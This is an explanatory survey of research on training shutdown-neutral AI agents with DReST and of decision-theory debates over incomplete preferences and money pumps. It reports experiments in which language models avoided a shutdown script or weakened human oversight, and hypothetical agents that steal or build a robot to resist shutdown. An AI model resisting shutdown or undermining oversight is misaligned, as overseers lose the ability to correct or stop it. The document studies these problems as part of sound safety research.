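Thornley and colleagues first tested DReST in small grid worlds. In their main example, a run lasts 4 timesteps unless the agent enters a square that adds another 4. The best coin it can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. They trained twenty agents for 131,072 episodes each, ten with DReST and ten with a reward equal to the coin's value.

An agent's usefulness was measured as the average share of the available coins it collected, given the length it chose. Its neutrality was measured as the entropy of its choice of length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses two lengths equally often.

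| Reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| DReST | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The DReST agents chose each length about half the time and learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents. But the researchers trained a new agent for each grid world, so they did not test how the agents behave on unfamiliar tasks.

In practice, developers may not know m, the best possible result for each length. Thornley and colleagues therefore ran another test without dividing by m, varying the value of one coin and keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10, so neither length had a probability above about 89 per cent.

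Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks on 976 grid worlds, including rotated and reflected copies, and tested the agents on 200 with new designs. They trained agents with PPO and with A2C, another policy-gradient method, for 100 million steps each. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Method and reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
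| A2C, ordinary | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

On grids not used in training, DReST agents were 11 per cent more useful than ordinary agents when both were trained with PPO. With A2C, the paper reports a gain of 18 per cent, though the rounded scores give 17. The ordinary agents were more useful on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing randomly kept the DReST agents from fitting those grids too closely.

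The usefulness measure may also explain part of the gain. It compares each result only with the best result for the chosen length, so it does not show which agents collected more coins overall. An agent that mixes lengths spends many of its runs on short tasks, which may be easier to complete perfectly.

### Tests on language models

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports fine-tuning Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 questions about tasks such as writing a policy memo. Each question offered a better and a worse result for both a short run and a long run. In one example, the scores were 7 and 6 for the short run and 10 and 8 for the long run.

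Before training, Qwen gave the long options a total probability of 0.995 and Llama gave them 0.789. After training, the figures were 0.487 for Qwen and 0.502 for Llama on 500 questions about new kinds of task. Both models almost never chose the worse result of either length.

The models had trained only on choices whose outcomes were certain, so the more important test was whether this training would carry over to gambles. The researchers asked them 500 questions like the one about the speech, in which a model can accept a lower score for each shutdown time to make a late shutdown more likely, which raises the expected score.

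| Model | Average probability of paying | Questions on which paying was the likeliest answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before DReST | 0.62 | 59 |
| Qwen, after DReST | 0.30 | 1 |
| Llama, before DReST | 0.42 | 53 |
| Llama, after DReST | 0.23 | 0 |

The training clearly carried over, but not completely. Neutrality requires that a model never pay to change the odds, and Qwen would still do so about three times in ten if it sampled its answers. By the researchers' definition, a model that sometimes chooses each answer has no preference between them, but Neutrality requires it to prefer leaving the odds alone. Developers could almost eliminate paying by making the model always give its most likely answer, but it would then choose the same length every time it faced the same question.

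The study compares the trained models with the same models before any fine-tuning, so other training on similar questions might also have lowered these figures. Cullen and colleagues made a closer comparison in the first version, using the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. A model trained on an ordinary reward chose to influence a human overseer in ways that weakened oversight on 91 of 100 questions, and a model trained with DReST did so on 47. But a model that had only learned to choose between two answers with equal probability would score about 50. Such random choice cannot explain the newer results, because Qwen's average fell well below 0.5 and Llama's started below 0.5 and fell further.

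Three sets of control questions tested whether the models responded to the right features. Qwen usually changed the odds when this improved the score for each shutdown time, did so close to half the time when it made no difference, and did so less than half the time when it made the scores worse. Llama tended not to change the odds even when doing so left its scores unchanged or improved them. It seems to have learned, in part, to avoid influencing shutdown at all, which may be safe but isn't Neutrality.

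### Does random choice show a missing preference?

An agent may choose at random because it cannot compare its options, because it finds them equally good, or because training rewarded it for mixing. Slightly improving one option can test the second explanation, because an agent that found the options equally good would then prefer the improved one.

Thornley and colleagues apply this test to choices from two of their grid worlds. In one, agents always chose a long run with a coin worth 2 over a long run with a coin worth 1, but chose at random between the better long run and a short run with a coin worth 1. In the other, agents chose at random between that short run and the worse long run. A single agent that made all three choices could not be indifferent between the lengths. However, the two worlds had separate agents, so the researchers predict, but have not shown, that one agent would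 make all three.

The first language-model study comes closer, because one model answered every question. The coins' values varied from question to question, yet the model's average neutrality was 0.97, so on most questions it split its choices almost evenly between the short and long runs. Even when the long run ended with a more valuable coin, the model did not choose it every time.

Complete preferences could also explain the even split. DReST divides each coin's value by m, so the best short run and the best long run both count as 1. A model could have learned to rank every option by its share of the best result available for its length. That ranking is complete and makes the two best runs exactly equal, which would lead to an even split.

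The same ranking would explain why a model declines to pay in the speech example. Leaving the odds alone gives the best available score at both shutdown times, so its share is 1 either way. Paying gives 3/4 of the best score for an early shutdown and 8/9 for a late one. A model that maximised its average share would therefore leave the odds alone, as would a model that followed Neutrality. These results show that DReST can produce much of the intended behaviour, but not that the models have incomplete preferences in the decision-theoretic sense.

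In the test without m, agents still mixed when one coin was worth ten times as much as the other, so mixing does not depend on an exact tie. But mixing could also be a learned habit, since DReST rewards agents for being unpredictable. A goalkeeper who cares only about saving penalties may likewise dive left or right at random, because a predictable goalkeeper saves fewer.

The explanation matters because the argument for Neutrality assumes that the agent lacks a preference. An agent that learned to aim for an even split might make a sacrifice to change a 90 per cent chance of early shutdown into a 50 per cent chance. The speech example would not reveal this habit, because the sacrifice there moves the odds from 60:40 to 30:70, which is further from even. Qwen's answers to the control questions are better evidence against the habit, because they mostly followed the scores for each shutdown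 time.

Thornley and colleagues argue that a competent agent would not give anything up to change the odds of its random choices, whatever causes them. Doing so would be like choosing to toss a coin and then paying to bias it, when you could have picked the outcome you wanted for free. They expect general training to remove such waste. The experiments have only partly tested this prediction about more capable agents.

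### Would it survive further training?

Developers usually train a model in several stages, so a later stage with ordinary rewards might undo the effects of DReST. Neither the grid-world study nor the language-model study reports a test of this, but the policy-gradient formula gives some idea of what to expect.

Suppose a single parameter sets the log-odds of choosing a long run, p is the resulting probability, and the rewards for long and short runs are R₁ and R₂. The gradient of the average reward is then

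p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₂).

If a long run earns 4 and a short run earns 2, the gradient is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and about 0.02 at p = 0.99. The gradient from an ordinary reward is therefore largest when the agent chooses each run half the time, which is what DReST trains it to do. In this simple model, an agent then trained on the ordinary reward would soon choose the long run nearly every time.

The problem arises only if, in later training, the agent can affect the length of its runs and longer runs earn more reward. Developers could also keep using DReST, because its multiplier works with any underlying reward. The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* recommends adding DReST to the environments that companies already use for training. It would then be part of the reward throughout, instead of an early stage that later training could reverse.

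An agent might also fill the gaps in its own preferences to protect itself from money pumps, which are series of trades that leave it worse off. Thornley thinks the agent could keep the gaps and still avoid money pumps by making a plan and sticking to it.

### Is the problem as hard as the theorems suggest?

Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out what happens when people ask an agent to shut down. A request is evidence that carrying on may do serious harm, so an agent might prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. He compares this to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. An agent that respects people's wishes would also care whether it had tampered with the button after such a request, which contradicts one of the theorem's assumptions.

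That would solve the problem for an agent that cares enough about what people want. Thornley designed POST for cases in which training has failed to produce such an agent. Thorstad accepts that agents will not always do what people want, but he thinks it is a much bigger assumption that they would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe. So the two mainly disagree about how badly training is likely to fail.

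Experiments on current models have not settled this question. Thorstad discusses a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved mathematics problems and learned partway through that a script would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, this fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5, 2 per cent for o3 and 72 per cent for Grok 4. Another team used clearer instructions and eliminated shutdown avoidance in three leading models. Thorstad therefore hesitates to treat the study as strong evidence that models resist shutdown when both the request and the reasons for it are clear. He also notes that the task involved no serious harm.

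### What Neutrality costs

Thorstad also argues that POST makes agents less capable. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in 2 timesteps, or press a button that gives it 3 more timesteps and collect a second coin. An ordinary agent presses the button, while a DReST agent does so only half the time. If the longer run offered a thousand coins, the DReST agent would still choose it only half the time, yet it would get a perfect usefulness score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

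In reply to this kind of worry, Thornley argues that a neutral agent can still plan ahead. Suppose it can earn $1 now, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. Neutrality+ adds the payoffs for early and late shutdown, so taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, and the agent invests. It will give up money now for more later, but it will not give up anything to make a later shutdown more likely.

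Neutrality can make an agent reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and it earns a further $100 if it is still running at the next step. The chance of shutdown before then is 1 per cent if it works honestly and 99 per cent if it steals. On average, the agent makes $100 by working honestly and $3 by stealing. But for any given shutdown time, it makes $1 more by stealing, so a neutral agent steals.

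Thornley answers that the agent will at least let people shut it down, and that they can then train it to avoid theft. This gives developers more than one chance to correct its goals, though they still have to notice each kind of bad behaviour, and some harm may be irreversible.

Thornley also accepts that a neutral agent might sometimes arrange in advance to resist shutdown. In one example, an agent will earn 5 if it receives good news and keeps running, and 2 otherwise. People will probably shut it down early if the news is good. The agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown only if the news is good, so a late shutdown becomes a sign of good news. The robot raises the average earnings for a late shutdown from 2.5 to about 3.3 and leaves those for an early shutdown at 2, so a neutral agent builds it. If the robot costs 1, the agent does not build it, because doing so would lower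 the sum of the two averages from 4.5 to about 3.3. Thornley therefore recommends making such arrangements expensive for the agent.

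## Can an agent with incomplete preferences be led into losses?

Thornley's shutdown proposal needs agents that can leave options unranked without doing badly as a result. An old argument in decision theory holds that they can't, because a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, may leave it with something worse than it had at the start. Critics use this argument to support three different claims:

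- Incomplete preferences are irrational.
- Other people can exploit an agent that has them.
- Such preferences won't last, because training will remove them or the agent will fill the gaps itself.

These claims need separate support because training could remove a rational pattern of preferences, and a pattern could be irrational even if nobody ever exploited it.

### The money pump

A money pump is a series of trades in which an agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. The best-known money pumps work on agents with cyclic preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022), a job candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant professorship to the full one. A dean charges $20 for each swap to a preferred contract, so after three swaps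 the candidate has the original contract again and is $60 poorer.

Incomplete preferences allow a similar loss without any circle. Suppose an agent ranks policies by Pareto dominance and holds A+ = (10, 1).

1. Someone offers to swap A+ for B = (4, 4). The two are unranked, so the agent may accept.
2. The same person then offers to swap B for A = (10, 0). These are also unranked, so the agent may accept again.

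The agent has now exchanged A+ for A, which is just as correct but longer. An agent with complete and transitive preferences would not do this. If it found B at least as good as A+, it would find B better than A and refuse the second swap.

Unlike the job candidate, the agent could have refused either swap without acting against its preferences. If it tosses a fair coin at each offer, it ends up with A only a quarter of the time. Gustafsson calls this a non-forcing money pump and notes that it is a poor way to exploit anyone, because the exploiter may just end up trading B for A+.

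### Is the loss a sign of irrationality?

To show that the agent has made a mistake, Gustafsson relies on several assumptions about choice:

- The agent knows in advance which offers it will get. Losing to someone who knows more is no sign of irrationality.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free.
- Only the options that the agent can still reach matter to its choice. Once it holds B, the loss of A+ is a sunk cost.
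- If a series of choices is irrational but the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices is irrational.
- Whether a choice is rational now does not depend on what the agent will in fact do later.

Accepting both swaps is irrational by the second assumption. The second swap can't be the mistake, because A+ is no longer available by then and the agent does not prefer B to A. So the first swap must be the mistake, even if the agent would have refused A afterwards.

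A cautious agent would therefore refuse B and avoid this pump, but Gustafsson has another that exploits its caution. Suppose the agent holds a policy with returns (10, 2) and gets up to four offers, one at a time, until it accepts one.

| Offer | Result of accepting | Possible results of refusing | Cautious choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A+ = (10, 1) | A or B | Accept |
| 2 | A = (10, 0) | B | Either |
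| 3 | B = (4, 4) | (10, 2) or (4, 3) | Accept |
| 4 | (4, 3) | (10, 2) | Either |

The agent works backwards from the last offer, which it might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer therefore risks (4, 3), which is worse than B, and cannot lead to anything it prefers to B. So it would accept B. At the first offer, refusing risks A, which is worse than A+, and again cannot lead to anything it prefers to A+. This time, the agent's preferences and caution force it into a loss, because it accepts A+ when it could have kept (10, 2) by refusing every offer.

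The argument needs one more assumption to show that incomplete preferences are irrational. Gustafsson holds that if preferences would force an agent to be irrational in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, because being rational should not depend on luck. On this view, it doesn't matter whether anyone is likely to make these four offers.

The money-pump argument is a weak basis for predictions about AI. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) criticises AI safety writers who cite "coherence theorems" to show that any agent must maximise expected utility or risk choosing dominated strategies. He argues that no such theorems exist, because money-pump arguments depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. He also points out that philosophers usually claim that rationality requires an agent to satisfy an axiom, while AI safety researchers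 predict that sufficiently advanced agents will satisfy it.

### A rule that blocks the pump

The standard defence is for the agent to follow a policy of never settling on an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. In the first example, an agent that swaps A+ for B has turned down A+. Since A is worse than A+, the agent refuses the second swap and keeps B, which is not worse than what it started with.

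The policy never makes the agent choose something it likes less, because it decides only between options that the agent leaves unranked. An agent with circular preferences can also avoid losses by sticking to a plan, but at some point it has to choose something it likes less.

Remembering past options doesn't prevent every loss. Suppose the agent holds A, can swap it for B, and can then swap B for A+. If it refuses B, it misses A+, even though it has turned down nothing better than A. Thornley's Caprice Rule prevents this loss too. The agent rules out any plan if another available plan has a result that dominates it, then chooses freely among the rest. Here it rules out keeping A, so it accepts B and may then either keep B or swap it for A+.

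The rule also protects the agent from the series of four offers. It permits only two results, (10, 2) and B, because every other available result is dominated by at least one of them. The agent therefore refuses the first two offers, and if it also refuses B, it refuses the last.

### What Petersen proves

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves more general results for a rule of this kind. He calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. An opportunistic agent avoids both forcing and non-forcing pumps.

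Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent finds the plans that are acceptable given its current options, then drops any that were worse than an alternative it had earlier. The theorems assume that if each option in a chain is at least as good as the next, the last is never strictly better than the first. All transitive preferences meet this condition. The theorems also assume that the number of plans is finite and that the agent's preferences don't change while it acts.

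| How the agent chooses | Conditions | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each offer in isolation | No chance events | Unexploitable |
| Follows the rule, reconsidering its plan at each step | No chance events, or none whose probability depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards | Opportunistic |
| Follows the rule, working backwards from later choices | Chance events allowed | Opportunistic |
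| Makes one plan and never departs from it | Chance events allowed | Opportunistic |

Petersen gives a case showing that an agent that works backwards can still pass up a sure gain if it doesn't compare its options with earlier ones. His theorems are consistent with Gustafsson's forcing pump because Gustafsson assumes that past options don't matter, and Petersen's rule drops that assumption.

Petersen also asks whether the rule gradually makes incomplete preferences complete, which he calls trammelling. He argues that it does not if the agent can foresee its choices. A mule that cannot compare hay with water has to walk towards one of them. We can then predict where it will end up, but it could have chosen either when it set out. He stresses that this part of his case is a conceptual argument, not a theorem.

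Offers the agent does not foresee are different, because its earlier trades can restrict how it responds. Suppose the agent swaps A+ for B without knowing that anyone will offer it A. When the offer comes, it must keep B, although it ranks neither A nor B above the other. Petersen proves a limit on this effect for decisions without chance events. The proof assumes that preferences are transitive and that the options fall into separate classes, with two options comparable only if they are in the same class, and always comparable if they are. The agent then still has at least as many options to choose from as there are classes.

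Pareto dominance does not meet this condition. A+ and B both dominate (3, 0), so each is comparable with it, but they are not comparable with each other. Thornley's shutdown proposal fits the condition better. If an agent ranks every pair of runs of the same length, each length is a separate class. With two lengths, the agent's choice between the best short run and the best long run therefore stays open.

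### Memory, foresight and history

An agent can follow the backward-looking policy only if it has a record of the options it turned down. An assistant that begins a new session with B, and has no record of having turned down A+, may accept A. DReST training gives an agent no practice at keeping such records across episodes, because the agent cannot remember earlier episodes.

To avoid missing gains, the agent also has to know which offers are coming. Otherwise, it can't tell that accepting B will lead to A+.

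The policy also makes choices depend on history. Two agents may both hold B and receive the same offer of A, but the one that once held A+ must refuse while the other may accept. Gustafsson regards this as a mistake about sunk costs. However, refusing leaves the agent no worse off by its own standards, since it doesn't prefer A to B. An agent that ignores its history in such choices risks ending up with A after having held A+.

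An observer might say that the first agent now simply prefers B to A. Thornley replies that the Caprice Rule allows behaviour that complete preferences would normally rule out. For example, an agent might swap A+ for B, swap B back for A+, and then refuse (4, 5). If it had made the first two swaps because it found A+ and B equally good, it would prefer (4, 5) to A+ and accept it. But one reader pointed out that an agent that preferred A+ and knew all the offers in advance could make the same choices, trading A+ away because it knew it could get it back.

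### A committee with vetoes

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) describes an agent that avoids the pump without remembering past options. Like Leonetti, he pictures the agent as a committee, but he lets each member, or subagent, veto any trade that lowers its utility. When the members disagree, the agent keeps what it has, whereas the agents in Thornley's proposal choose at random.

For Pareto dominance, the committee has one member who cares about correctness and another who cares about brevity. The correctness member vetoes the swap from A+ to B, so the agent never makes the first trade in the money pump. Wentworth argues that a committee can represent any preferences without cycles, and that it needs only finitely many members if there are finitely many options.

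The vetoes have a cost. A committee that holds A refuses B, even if it could then have swapped B for A+.

### Why the members might give up their vetoes

Wentworth later changed his mind about these committees. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that the members would gain by agreeing in advance to trades that complete the committee's preferences. Their example is about pizza toppings, but the argument also applies to the three policies.

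Suppose the committee starts with A or B, with equal probability, and gets at most one offer. If it holds A, there is a 40 per cent chance of an offer to swap it for B. If it holds B, there is an 80 per cent chance of an offer to swap it for A+. The correctness member vetoes the first swap and the brevity member vetoes the second, so the committee always keeps what it started with.

The members could sign a contract before they know which policy they will start with. The correctness member would give up its veto on swapping A for B. In return, the brevity member would give up its veto on swapping B for A+, either always or with an agreed probability.

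| Contract | Ends with A (%) | Ends with B (%) | Ends with A+ (%) | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 0 | (7, 2) |
| Brevity gives up its veto half the time | 30 | 50 | 20 | (7, 2.2) |
| Brevity always gives up its veto | 30 | 30 | 40 | (8.2, 1.6) |

The brevity member would reject the contract in the last row, because average brevity falls from 2 to 1.6. In the row above, B is as likely as before, and 20 percentage points of probability have moved from A to A+. If the brevity member gives up its veto slightly more often, 52 per cent of the time, both members gain, with an average return of about (7.05, 2.18).

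Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a contract exists whenever the agent prefers one option to another and ranks neither against a third. Here, the agent prefers A+ to A and ranks neither against B. The contract helps only if the agent has some chance of receiving the relevant offers.

The committee now acts as if it used a weighted sum. With weights of 1 on correctness and 2 on brevity, A scores 10 while A+ and B both score 12. An agent that maximised this sum would always swap A for B and would be indifferent to swapping B for A+. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences of this kind are unstable, and that only preferences equivalent to maximising a utility function will last.

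They present the argument as an intuitive sketch and list several weaknesses. The members ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract. They might also disagree about which offers are likely, and then there may be no contract that suits them both.

### Where the two sides disagree

In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objects that Wentworth and Lorell consider only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, the short-sighted veto. An agent that applied the Caprice Rule before it knew its starting policy would reject a plan never to trade, because (7, 2.2) dominates (7, 2). It could make the same gain without a contract, as long as it then kept to its plan.

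Thornley adds that a missed gain puts no pressure on the agent to change. If the agent knows that B leads to A+, it can follow the Caprice Rule. If it doesn't know, it never learns that it could have had A+. Wentworth answers that real agents often expect future offers but do not know which ones will come.

Thornley extends the rule to such cases by treating an uncertain plan as a gamble. Suppose the agent holds A and can swap it for B. If it does, there is a 50 per cent chance that it will later be offered A+ in exchange for B. If the agent plans to accept both swaps, its average return is (7, 2.5). The agent does not rank this against A, so it may refuse B.

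One reader thought refusing was still a mistake, since the gamble gives the agent either A+, which is better than A, or B, which is not worse. Thornley replies that "not worse" is too weak a standard, because B gives up 6 points of correctness. Applied generally, the reader's principle would rank the following options in a circle, each above the next:

1. B
2. a coin toss between (4, 3) and A+
3. A
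4. a coin toss between (9, 0) and (4, 5)
5. B again

In a separate exchange with Petersen, Wentworth argues that Petersen's rule makes all the trammelling happen at the start instead of preventing it. The agent picks one of several acceptable plans and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. If the plan involves someone pressing the shutdown button, the agent might stop its operators from changing course.

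Petersen replies that choosing a plan does not reveal a preference for it. An agent that picks B from A, A+ and B today might pick A+ from the same options tomorrow. He also says that the shutdown proposal needs an agent that does not mind which of several plans it follows, because such an agent has no reason to change the odds between them. But he had not yet worked out how his rule would interact with the proposal's other conditions.

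The committee example shows why both descriptions can seem right. Three of the plans available at the start have average returns of (8.2, 1.6), (7, 2.2) and (5.8, 2.8). No available plan dominates any of them, and each maximises the same weighted sum, with weights of 1 and 2. Someone who watched the agent carry out any of them could describe it as maximising that sum. Petersen argues that the agent's preferences did not favour those weights over others. For shutdown, the useful test is whether the agent would give something up to switch from one plan to another, and neither the money pump nor the committee model settles that.

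### Would training or self-modification fill the gaps?

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that evolution, gradient descent or a designer could do the planning that the short-sighted committee does not. Thornley accepts that such a process could complete an agent's preferences, and that gradient descent might make this hard to avoid, but replies that developers can try to train for incomplete preferences.

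The pressure from training also depends on how common each trade is. Suppose a short-sighted agent chooses between A and B. In some cases, choosing B would lead to an offer of A+, so an agent that chooses A misses something better. In the others, choosing A would lead to an offer of (4, 5), so an agent that chooses B misses something better. If the two cases are equally common, the agent misses out half the time whatever it prefers. If the first makes up 60 per cent of cases, an agent that always chooses B misses out only 40 per cent of the time, which creates pressure towards a preference for B.

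This argument shows what training could reward, but not how training changes a real model. Neither side reports an experiment testing whether incomplete preferences disappear. The policy-gradient formula for choosing between short and long runs gives some support to the worry that they do, since the gradient from an ordinary reward is largest when the agent is equally likely to choose either.

An agent might also change its own preferences. Agents usually have a reason not to, because the change would lead to choices they now consider worse. Thornley concedes that this reason may not apply when an agent leaves two options unranked. If an agent with such a gap between A+ and B came to prefer B, it would choose B more often, but it does not now object to choosing B. It therefore has no clear reason either to fill the gap or to keep it. Thornley calls this a serious limitation. One remedy he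 considers is to train agents to keep their current pattern of preferences, though he would not want to rely on it.
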